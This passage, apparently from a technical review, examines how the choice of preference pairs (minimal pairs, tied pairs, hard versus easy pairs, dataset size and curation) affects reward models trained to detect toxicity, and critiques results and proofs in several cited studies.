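| Polite comment about administrators, reworded politely | +0.05 | +0.37 | +0.49 |
| Polite comment about Serbian history, rewritten with insults | −7.11 | −14.10 | −25.60 |

Both reconstructed models' scores changed more with the polite rewording in the second row than with the insult in the first. The smaller model's score fell by 14 when the researchers rewrote a whole comment to be abusive. But that rewrite also changed most of the other words, and a large gap between two texts that differ in many ways is weak evidence that a model has learned about toxicity. These are only a few comments, and some polite rewordings had little effect, as the third row shows.

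The opposite of a minimal pair is a dataset in which every toxic text shares some irrelevant property. Suppose all the toxic comments mention a particular religious group and none of the non-toxic ones do. Let the first feature be the absence of an insult and the second the absence of the group's name. Every pair then has x = (1, 1), and the data determines only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 4, weights of (4, 0) and (0, 4) fit equally well. But a model with weights (0, 4) would reward insults as highly as compliments and penalise every mention of the group. Gradient descent from zero would end at (2, 2), so a polite comment that names the group would lose as much reward as an insult that doesn't name it.

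More data of the same kind cannot fix this. With 1,000 pairs where x = (1, 1) and 10 minimal pairs that differ only in the insult, the standard error of each weight at Δ = 0 is about 0.63. Another 1,000 pairs with x = (1, 1) leave the error on the insult weight at 0.63 and hardly change the error on the group-name weight, because only the minimal pairs separate the effect of the insult from that of the group's name.

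Developers can also teach the model directly that a feature is irrelevant by labelling two texts that differ in that feature as tied, which makes the loss smallest when their scores are equal. For example, a tied pair of polite answers, one short and one long, would push the weight on length towards zero. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines tied pairs with pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one quality of an answer. The combination raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench by up to 13.2%. That part mostly concerns harmful requests rather than insults, and the figure does not separate the effect of the edited pairs from that of the tied ones.

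Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other properties can change along with the intended one. For example, making an answer clearer may also change its length. They address this by showing the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labeling them as tied, since neither answers that question. For toxicity, this label would be wrong if only one of the answers contained an insult, because an insult is toxic whatever the question. The two texts in a tied pair for toxicity must be equally toxic or equally harmless.

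### When the difference is small

The gradient also grows with |x|, so minimal pairs tend to produce smaller gradients. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs with nearly the same reward gap and found larger gradients for pairs whose texts were further apart in the model's representation. Near-identical texts got weak updates even when the model ranked them in the wrong order. If adding a short insult changes the representation by 0.1 and changing the topic changes it by 1, the pair that differs in topic has ten times the gradient at the same Δ.

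In principle, the insult pair is still as useful for predicting other pairs like it. Ten pairs of length 0.1 give a standard error of 6.3 on the weight, but the gap of a similar pair is only 0.1 times the weight, so the error on the gap is 0.63, the same as for pairs of length 1. But the model needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same gap, and training may stop before the weight gets that large or may penalize large weights.

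Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its texts, relative to a running average. For a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 75.4% to 80.7% but left accuracy on safety at 78.0%. In their three other combinations of model and dataset, safety accuracy changed by +2.5, +0.1 and −1.1 points, so the benefit for toxicity is uncertain. The benefit might be greater for a dataset with many minimal pairs, because these are more like the reasoning examples, where one mistake often separates the two answers.

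Some researchers define informative pairs as those with very different answers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, called a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity of its two answers was below 0.8, and compared these pairs with a random sample of the same size. The selected pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. This definition measures how different two answers are, but not which features differ. It would exclude most minimal pairs and include the polite comment paired with a rant about football.

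### How the loss treats redundant pairs

Adding a pair never reduces the information about any weight, because each pair's contribution to the information matrix is zero or positive in every direction. If the model can represent the true reward and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, redundant pairs waste labelling effort but should not make the estimate less precise. Something else, possibly the loss function, must explain the fall in Kendall's τ that Joselowitz and colleagues saw after adding non-toxic examples.

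The loss printed in their paper is −Δ for a pair in the right order and −2Δ for a pair in the wrong order, so its slope never falls to zero. The table compares how strongly each loss widens the gap of a single pair, before multiplying by |x|.

| Reward gap Δ | Bradley–Terry | Hinge, M = 1 | Printed piecewise-linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
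| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 1 |

With the piecewise-linear loss, a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide gap influences training as much as one it barely ranks correctly. As with the hinge loss, training needs a limit on the scale of the scores, here on the length of w. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, the best w under this limit points along the average difference vector, and a direction gets weight in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

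With the same 1,000 swearing pairs and 10 contempt pairs, and the length of w limited to 10, the piecewise-linear loss gives weights of about 10 for swearing and 0.10 for contempt. Adding another 1,000 swearing pairs halves the contempt weight to 0.05. The Bradley–Terry loss gives 8.8 and 4.8, and the extra pairs lower the contempt weight only to 4.4. The hinge loss with M = 1 is zero whenever both weights are at least 1, so the extra pairs have no effect.

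Redundant pairs can therefore drown out rarer kinds of toxicity under the printed loss. In the toy experiment, extra completions with the same few non-toxic adjectives would keep pulling w towards those adjectives. The larger experiments used a somewhat different loss, with a minimum reward margin of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, and penalty factors of 5 and 10 instead of 2. If the margin works as in a hinge loss, pairs beyond it add nothing to the loss. Judging from the average test scores and their spread, roughly three-quarters of the possible toxic and non-toxic pairings exceed the margin for the smaller model, and nearly nine-tenths for the larger one. The paper does not give a margin for the toy experiment, where the fall occurred. Repeating that experiment with the Bradley–Terry loss would show whether the fall came from the data or from the loss.

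### When training changes the features

All of these calculations treat h(o) as fixed. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption, but point out that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, could adjust the features while training the reward model. In that case, a swearing pair can change how the network represents contempt, so its effect is no longer confined to one direction. This may help if the network learns a general feature for hostility, or do harm if it comes to represent hostility as swearing alone. We can't tell which will happen from the final layer's information matrix.

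The measured size of a difference vector also changes during training, so Xie and colleagues' correction tracks it with a running average. Without the running average, the Gemma model's average RewardBench score fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% it scored with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their formula for the gradient is exact only for the final linear layer. For the layers below it, they prove only an upper limit, assuming that the network responds smoothly to small changes.

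Shen, Sun and Ton deal with changing features by applying the linear formula to the last layer and recalculating it after each round of labelling. Their method worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, which is consistent with the matrix soon going out of date. But they trained only a small network on top of fixed text representations, and they caution that selection depends on those representations being informative. If a sneer and a compliment have almost the same representation, x is close to zero and the formula will rank that pair last, even though the developer needs it.

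## Are hard pairs or easy pairs more useful?

A pair is hard for a reward model if the model ranks it in the wrong order or gives its two texts nearly the same score. It is easy if the reward gap Δ is positive and large. The information formula for a linear reward model favours near-ties, but it assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve. When those assumptions fail, hard pairs may be useless or harmful. Some experiments have found hard pairs more useful, and others have found easy pairs more useful.

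### Failure-aware IRL

The main evidence on toxicity comes from Patel and colleagues, who introduced failure-aware IRL in October 2025. Standard IRL treats all pairs alike, while failure-aware IRL puts extra weight on "failures", the pairs that the reward model misranks or nearly ties. Both methods use the same 20,000 pairs per model family.

1. The reward model scores both texts in every pair of a small batch, which gives the gap Δ for each pair.
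2. The algorithm flags failures. A margin rule flags every pair with a gap at or below a threshold γ. If toxicity labels are available, a label rule also flags pairs in which a text's score falls on the wrong side of zero.
3. Two parts of the model, called heads, each score the text, and the reward is the sum of their scores. The base head learns from all pairs and the failure head only from flagged ones. Flagged pairs also face a stricter loss. For the hinge loss, this means a margin above the usual 0.8, and for the softmax loss a temperature below the usual 1.
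4. The optimiser reduces the total loss, L_base + λ·L_fail + (λ/2)·|w_F|², where w_F holds the weights of the failure head. The factor λ starts at 10 and decays, so failures matter most early in training.

Patel and colleagues describe a schedule that moves from clear errors to subtle ones. With the margin rule, the share of flagged pairs falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds of training. As the share shrinks, the rule flags only the pairs with the lowest gaps in each round, which seems to reverse that schedule. The flagged pairs may still become subtler if the model has already corrected its worst errors.

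The second head adds no new reward functions to a linear reward model, because the sum of two linear functions of h(o) is also linear in h(o). It only changes how training arrives at the weights. The experiments used a small two-layer network on top of sentence embeddings, where a second head could add more.

The table gives the results for pairs from Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters.

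| Loss | Rule for failures | F1 | AUC | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none (standard IRL) | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Softmax | none (standard IRL) | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Hinge | label rule | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Softmax | label rule | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Hinge | margin rule | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
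| Softmax | margin rule | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The softmax loss with the margin rule has the best F1 and AUC. But the two margin-rule variants are the furthest from the true reward by STARC, which compares the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. In the paper's table, the softmax loss with the label rule has the lowest STARC distance, 11% below standard IRL, although Patel and colleagues write in the text that the margin rule has the lowest and reduces it by up to 24%. With the hinge loss, the margin rule raised the distance by 24%, so they may have reported this rise as a fall. STARC also varied more between runs for all four failure-aware variants than for either version of standard IRL, contrary to their claim that their method varies less.

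The STARC values may be poor partly because some near-ties should be ties, since both outputs in a pair can be harmless. The margin rule flags such a pair if its scores are close and then pushes the scores apart, whereas the label rule leaves the pair alone if both texts score as harmless.

Another experiment by Patel and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share in which the base model's output was toxic and the aligned model's was not. When this share was small, failure-aware IRL did about as well as standard IRL or slightly worse. As the share grew, failure-aware IRL improved faster than standard IRL and reached the lowest STARC distance.

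On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, the softmax variant with the margin rule classified 82.5% correctly, compared with 77.0% for standard IRL. The gain varied by type of toxicity. Among obscene comments, the failure-aware model was right on 496 that the standard one got wrong, and the reverse was true for 89. For threats, the rarest type, the counts were 31 and 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

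Patel and colleagues then retrained SmolLM2-360M, another small language model, with each of three rewards. Its toxicity rate was about 6% with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward, a public toxicity classifier. They do not say in the text which failure-aware variant they used. If it was one of the margin-rule variants, a reward with a poor STARC distance still produced a less toxic language model than the standard IRL reward did.

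All six variants learn from the same pairs, so this experiment doesn't compare a small dataset with a large one. It also has no control that applies the second head and the stricter loss to randomly chosen pairs, so some of the gain could come from those additions rather than from the choice of hard pairs.

### What the theorem proves

Patel and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why failures should help. Many weight vectors w can satisfy every preference pair, and IRL cannot identify the true one among them. These vectors form the feasible set. With the hinge loss, an ordinary pair requires w·x ≥ M and a failure requires w·x ≥ M_fail, where x is the pair's difference vector and M_fail > M. Any w that meets the stricter requirements also meets the ordinary ones, so the feasible set cannot grow and usually shrinks.

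This is equally true of easy pairs. A stricter margin on any group of pairs can shrink the feasible set in the same way, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer failures.

The smaller set may also contain all the same rankings. For example, suppose a model has one weight for swearing and one for contempt, and the contempt pairs are the failures, with M = 0.8 and M_fail = 1.6. Weights of (1, 1) satisfy the ordinary margin but not the stricter one, and doubling them to (2, 2) satisfies both without changing how the model ranks any text. In general, multiplying any feasible w by M_fail/M meets the stricter margin, so the new constraints rule out no rankings unless something limits the size of w. Patel and colleagues note in an appendix that the margin is arbitrary because it can be rescaled together with the weights.

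Limiting the length of w makes the margin constraint restrict which weights are possible, but the constraint can then rule out the true reward. Suppose the length of w cannot exceed 2. Equal weights can then be at most 1.41 each, but the contempt pairs require a weight of at least 1.6 on contempt. Every w that meets both conditions therefore weights contempt at least 1.33 times as heavily as swearing. If the two are actually equally bad, the stricter margin has ruled out the true reward.

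According to one corollary, no measure of spread over the feasible set can increase, including the variance between training runs and the distance to the true reward. This is true of the greatest distance between any two points in the set, but averages such as the variance can increase. For example, the set could be a triangle with a base of 4, a height of 1 and its tip above the middle of the base. Cutting off the top half leaves the greatest distance at 4 but raises the variance of a randomly chosen point from 0.72 to 0.85, because the points in the narrow tip were all close to the middle.

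The proof for the softmax loss also contains a mistake. It relies on the claim that lowering the temperature always increases a pair's loss, which is true only for misranked pairs. For a correctly ranked pair with Δ = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. The proof therefore fails for correctly ranked near-ties, which are among the pairs the method is meant to use. Failure-aware IRL may still work, but the case for it rests on the experiments.

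### Selecting pairs for a reward model

In 2024, Shen and colleagues selected pairs of dissimilar answers, which mainly helped their smallest reward model. Perhaps a small model needs an obvious contrast, while a larger one can find the relevant difference between two similar texts. But similarity is a poor measure of difficulty, since two nearly identical texts make an easy pair if one ends in a swearword.

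In August 2025, a more direct test appeared. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured difficulty with a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best possible π in reverse. If π is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β), then R equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any DPO-trained model therefore has an implicit reward, and the gap for a pair is

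Δ = β·log[π(o+|x)/π_ref(o+|x)] − β·log[π(o-|x)/π_ref(o-|x)],

where x is the prompt.

Qi and colleagues calculated this gap for every pair in four datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter model, and kept the 10% with the lowest values. The gap is signed, so pairs that the selecting model ranks in the wrong order were selected first. They then trained a separate 2-billion-parameter reward model on the selected pairs. For comparison, they trained others on a random 10%, on the full set and on 10% chosen by SDPO, a method they describe as favouring wide gaps and low uncertainty. The table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench.

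| Dataset | Pairs in full set | Hardest 10% | SDPO 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 80.6% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 84.5% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 76.3% | 75.4% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 82.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

Training on the hardest 10% of pairs gave the best safety accuracy on all four datasets, 1.4 to 4.3 points above the full set, though Qi and colleagues give no margin of error. This is the strongest evidence here for using hard pairs in reward modelling, but the safety test mostly covers harmful requests, not insults.

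On the whole benchmark, however, training on the full set gave better results than training on the hardest 10% for three of the four datasets. The largest loss was in Skywork's reasoning score, which fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. In a test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the overall score was 70.5% with the hardest 10%, 68.0% with a random 10% and 71.1% with all the pairs.

On SHP, narrowing the selection from the hardest 10% of pairs to the hardest 5% lowered safety accuracy from 80.6% to 61.8%. A shortage of pairs can't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 6,100 that worked well on UltraFeedback. The hardest pairs in SHP may include many with wrong labels or with differences that the reward model can't learn.

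Answer length accounts for part of the method's success. The selected pairs had longer answers than average, and choosing the longest 10% of Skywork instead of a random selection raised the overall score from 71.9% to 73.0%. Selecting by reward gap raised it to 75.9%, so most of the gain must come from something other than length.

This selection saves training time but not labelling. The sign of the gap depends on which answer people preferred, so every pair needs a label before selection starts. The model that selected the pairs had also been trained on preference data of its own. The result therefore shows that a reward model can be trained without most of the labelled pairs, but not that a developer could have collected only a tenth of them.

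### Training a language model directly on pairs

Other studies use DPO to train the language model itself, called the policy. Their results may not apply to reward models, because in DPO the preferred answer is also an example of what to write. A pair of poor answers can teach a reward model a useful distinction but give a policy a poor example to follow.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the reward gap while keeping the number of pairs the same. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a public reward model. For each prompt they selected the best answer, the worst, and the five with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. These seven answers can be paired in 21 ways. The researchers built a dataset from each pairing and trained four language models on each one.

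The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 general instructions. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer the answer at μ + 2σ to the one at μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.18%. When the rejected answer was at μ + σ instead, the win rate fell to 34.63%. The preferred answers were the same in both cases, so the narrower gap must have caused the fall. In a similar dataset that paired the best answer with the one at μ + 2σ, the training loss barely improved, which suggests that the model couldn't tell the two answers apart.

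Pairing the best answer with the worst, which gives the widest gap, produced a win rate about 3 points lower than pairing an answer at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ. The best-worst pairing also had the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. In practice, they suggest using the worst of five random answers as the rejected answer, in place of one at μ − 2σ. If scores follow a normal distribution, however, the worst of five is on average only 1.16σ below the mean. The exact position of the rejected answer may therefore matter less than avoiding both extremes.

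Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that hard pairs were harmful even when they occurred naturally in the data. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times with different splits, then ranked the pairs by average loss. The ranking was stable between runs, so it was not just due to chance in one run.

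They then trained only on the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, dropping the harder half raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The final method also presented pairs in order of difficulty, but separate tests showed that leaving out the hard pairs produced most of the benefit. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch did not prevent the harm from hard pairs. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent it either, which suggests that most of these labels were not simply reversed.

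Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. To support this, they trained three sizes of the Qwen language model on a smaller dataset to find what share of the pairs, starting with the easiest, gave the best result. It was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. They make this claim only for DPO, not for RLHF.

Qi and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, and their results are hard to reconcile with this. On UltraFeedback, training on the hardest 10% of pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 18.41%, about the same as the full set (18.44%) and better than a random 10% (17.53%). On Skywork, the hardest 10% did better than the full set (20.56% vs. 18.13%). The pairs that SDPO selected for their wide gaps did no better than random pairs on any of the four datasets.

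Some of the disagreement may come from how much data each study kept. Gao and colleagues kept at least half the pairs in their main experiments, and found that keeping too small a share of easy ones also hurt performance. A poor result for 10% of mostly easy pairs is therefore compatible with their findings. The good result for the hardest 10% is harder to explain, but the two studies define "hard" differently. Gao and colleagues used copies of the model they were training, whereas Qi and colleagues used a separate model already trained with DPO. A pair that is nearly tied for one model may be easy for another. Neither study checked this by training on the other's selection.

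### How the choice depends on the amount of data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, offer a theory in which both sides can be right. They study a perceptron, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x. A "teacher" with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to learn those weights from the labeled examples. The student first trains briefly to get a rough estimate of w. The researchers use this estimate to rank the examples by margin, which is how far each lies on the correct side of the boundary, and then train a new student on a selection. For a linear reward model, x is the difference vector of a pair and the margin is the reward gap Δ, so the theory carries over almost directly.

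Which examples are best to keep depends on how many there are per weight. When examples are scarce, keeping the easiest works best, and keeping the hardest works worse than keeping a random sample. When examples are plentiful, keeping the hardest works best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies. Hard examples help to place it exactly, which is of little use until the model has the rough position. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

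Selection can also change how quickly extra data reduces the error. With random examples, the perceptron's error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because each new example adds less information than the one before. If the researchers keep a smaller share of the pool as it grows, each example they keep continues to add information, and the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. Always keeping the same share, such as the hardest 10%, eventually brings back the slower 1/n rate.

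These gains need an accurate measure of difficulty. In the theory, accuracy depends on the angle between the rough estimate of w and the true w. At an angle of 10°, keeping less than the hardest 24% of examples brings no further benefit, however large the pool. At 20° the limit is 46%. For the random inputs in this theory, a rough model at 20° gets only 11% of examples wrong. Reward models often misrank a larger share of human preference pairs, so the theory gives little support for keeping only a tenth, even though that worked for Qi and colleagues. The theory also assumes that the teacher never mislabels an example, but human raters mislabel close pairs most often.

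Pretraining may reduce the amount of data a model needs before hard examples become useful. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, pretrained on a large collection, on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10. It matched or exceeded the result of fine-tuning on the full dataset. A pretrained language model may likewise have learned enough about insults to benefit from hard pairs early on. This could also explain why the larger models in Gao and colleagues' study could use more of the hard pairs. According to the perceptron theory, a model with more weights should need easier examples because it has fewer examples per weight, but a larger language model also starts with more knowledge from pretraining.

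For a toxicity reward model, the theory suggests starting with clear insults and moving to near-ties once the model ranks the clear cases reliably. The developer should measure that reliability on the model being trained. If a different model selects the pairs and already recognises swearing, it will score the two sides of most swearing pairs far apart and discard those pairs, which may leave the new reward model too few to learn from. Sorscher and colleagues found a related problem when selecting images by difficulty. Every measure they tested made the classes more unequal and reduced accuracy, so they had to limit the imbalance to keep accuracy up. A developer could do the same with toxicity data by setting a minimum number of pairs for each type of toxicity, including the obvious ones.

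## When does a larger dataset train a better reward model?

On the safety part of RewardBench, Qi and colleagues got their best results from the hardest tenth of the pairs, and Joselowitz and colleagues used only about 500 sentences in their toy experiment. Three other studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reward models kept improving as the training set grew to tens of thousands of pairs or far more. But most of the extra pairs in those studies came with new prompts, while the extra completions in the toy experiment reused the same few dozen adjectives.

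### From 5,000 to 100,000 pairs

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use IRL, as the toy experiment did, but on a larger scale and with Llama-2-7B as the base model. They run RLHF with a public reward model, so they know the true reward and can compare it with the one IRL reconstructs.

For each prompt, the reconstructed reward model scores one output from the aligned model and four from the base model, and has to pick out the aligned one. The loss is

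−log[exp(R(o+)) / (exp(R(o+)) + Σ exp(R(o-)))],

where the sum runs over the base model's outputs. With a single base output, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

The table shows how the results changed with the number of pairs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the reconstructed and true rewards rank the texts in the same order. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the aligned model with a language model trained on the reconstructed reward, and is 0 when the two models give every text the same probability.

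| Pairs | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 80.2% | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 84.1% | 0.038 |
| 25,000 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 86.5% | 0.26 (probably 0.026) |
| 50,000 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 87.8% | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 88.1% | 0.020 |

Beigi and colleagues write in the text that divergence fell from 0.58 to 0.21, which is ten times the values in their table. The table is more likely to be right, because their main results list a divergence of 0.021 for a reconstruction with the same correlation and accuracy as the 50,000-pair model.

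Doubling the data from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs raised accuracy by 3.9 points, but doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 raised it by only 0.3. With 50,000 pairs, increasing the reward model from 24 million to 98 million parameters raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.89, but increasing it to 210 million brought no further gain. Beigi and colleagues suggest that results are limited by the amount of information in the contrasts between the two models. They did not train the largest network on more than 50,000 pairs, so increasing data and network size together might still have improved the results.

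The correlation may also stay below 1 however much data is used. The pairs determine only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can be off by an arbitrary constant. These constants would limit the correlation if Beigi and colleagues calculated it over texts from many prompts. The correlation also depended on the choice of true reward, ranging from 0.81 to 0.89 across five public reward models at the default size of 50,000 pairs. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from ten times more data.

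Another of their experiments gives some evidence on whether new prompts help more than extra outputs for existing ones. Accuracy was 85.2% with one base output per prompt, 87.8% with four and 88.2% with sixteen. If each "pair" in the paper is one prompt, as the training times suggest, 25,000 prompts with four base outputs each gave 86.5% and 50,000 prompts with two each gave 86.1%. The first set has 125,000 texts and the second 150,000, so at this scale extra outputs helped about as much as extra prompts. Beigi and colleagues did not select pairs by how strongly the texts contrasted, so 10,000 well-chosen pairs might have matched their 50,000.

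### A scaling law for comparisons

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data or computing power. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fitted one for the number of comparisons, n. A public reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges and supplied the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They tested each one by best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the true reward at the best value of N. The law is

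peak gain = a + b·√(log n).

The gain is the rise in true reward over that of an average answer, in standard deviations, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Aouad and colleagues do not report the values of a and b, but the formula still shows how the benefit of ten times more data changes with n.

| Number of comparisons | Rise in peak gain | Share of the rise from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
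| 600 to 6,000 | 0.42b | 41% |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 0.37b | 36% |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 0.34b | 33% |
| 300,000 to 3 million (extrapolated) | 0.31b | 30% |

Under the √(log n) formula, each tenfold increase in dataset size adds a little less than the one before, but the gains never stop. For the smallest reward model, this formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation among ten training runs, compared with 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. The choice between √(log n) and log n is uncertain in several settings, but it makes little practical difference. With log n, every tenfold increase would add 37% of the total gain between n = 600 and n = 300,000.

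The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple model of choosing the best answer. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of m random answers is then about s·√(2·log m) above the average. A dataset of n comparisons covers at most 2n answers and, in this model, contains no information about any other answer. If a fraction q of all answers suits a new prompt, the language model can choose among about 2qn known ones. Aouad and colleagues prove that

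gain ≤ s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2qn)}),

where K is the divergence budget, the KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows. They show that the right K grows roughly as log(qn), so ten times more comparisons allow K to rise by about 2.3. A developer with a small dataset should therefore keep the language model closer to its starting point, for instance by setting a higher β in RLHF.

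### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

Every prompt in this experiment contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons meant going from 2 prompts to 1,000. The law therefore describes the effect of adding prompts and does not predict the result of collecting 300,000 comparisons on the same two prompts.

We also can't tell how many of the 300 comparisons per prompt were redundant. Perhaps 30 per prompt would have worked almost as well, in which case most of the largest dataset added very little. A direct test would keep n at 30,000 and compare 100 prompts with 300 pairs each against 1,000 prompts with 30 pairs each.

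The number of training steps also rose with the size of the dataset. Each step used 600 comparisons and training made a single pass, so the smallest dataset gave one step and the largest gave 500. Aouad and colleagues chose the learning rate in trial runs with 75,000 comparisons, and a single step at that rate may have left the smallest model undertrained. Some of the apparent benefit of more data could therefore come from longer training.

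The theory doesn't help much with selection either. It assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so learning that one insult is bad gives no information about the next, and no two texts are redundant in the sense used here. It also assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, which rules out picking them by reward gap. The law predicts results for unselected data, so a good result from a selected tenth of the data would not contradict it.

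### Curating 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They then trained eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with the Bradley–Terry loss. Requests for information and coding questions make up 73% of the prompts, so toxicity is a small part of the collection.

They started with about 80,000 pairs and ran the following loop eight times.

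1. They train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on pairs that people have verified.
2. For each verified pair, they look for similar pairs in a large unverified pool. A pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order brings in eight others. A correctly ranked pair brings in 8·(1 − σ(Δ)), rounded up, which is four if σ(Δ) is 0.6 and one if it is 0.95.
3. Several language models judge the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples, and the researchers combine the verdicts.
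4. Human annotators verify more pairs. They may use search engines and language models, but they make the final decision themselves.

The loop concentrates on hard pairs, as failure-aware IRL does, but every pair it retrieves also gets a new label. If a pair looks hard only because its old label is wrong, the judges can correct the label before training.

The eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Tens of millions of other pairs went through an automatic filter without human review. The filter uses a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It keeps a pair if the original label agrees with that model and with either the main reward model or the language-model judges.

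### Separating quantity from curation

Liu and colleagues tested an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to find out how much of the benefit came from its size. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the automatic stage produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the starting data. The table gives average benchmark scores for the eight rounds before that stage.

| Training data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
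|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Curation by models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curation with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human-guided curation removed pairs and still raised the score by 8 points, compared with 2.2 points for the full uncurated set. Each round also targeted new pairs at the current model's mistakes, so the 8-point gain is not purely an effect of size.

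Dataset size varied less in an experiment on human annotation, in which the same annotators worked on three comparable subsets. The reward model's score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they used the full procedure with outside tools.

Merging public datasets without curation did not improve on the best single dataset. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 datasets and another on all of them together. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4 on seven benchmarks, and the combined model averaged 68.9. The model trained on the RLHFlow set, which has about 100,000 pairs, also averaged 68.9. A model trained on what appears to be the same mixture without its safety pairs averaged 66.2, so adding safety pairs to that mixture helped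 more than adding all the other datasets to the RLHFlow set.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.8% of the 16 million curated pairs, about 290,000, outperformed the previous best public model, which had 70 billion parameters. That is still hundreds of times more data than the toy experiment used, and it wasn't cheap to produce because the researchers needed the whole curation loop. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for one labelled by language models with human examples, and $0.01 for one from the automatic stage. At those prices, 290,000 pairs from the automatic stage cost $2,900 and 6,000 human-verified pairs cost $3,000, but the automatic stage depends on the human labels.

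The safety results depend on the benchmark. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.7, about the same as the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 96.9. On the harmlessness part of another benchmark, RMB, where the reward model has to find the best of several answers, the new model scored 82.8 and the earlier one 59.9. Neither test focuses on insults, and the models differ in size as well as data, so the 23-point gain is only a rough guide to how much curated data could improve toxicity reward models.

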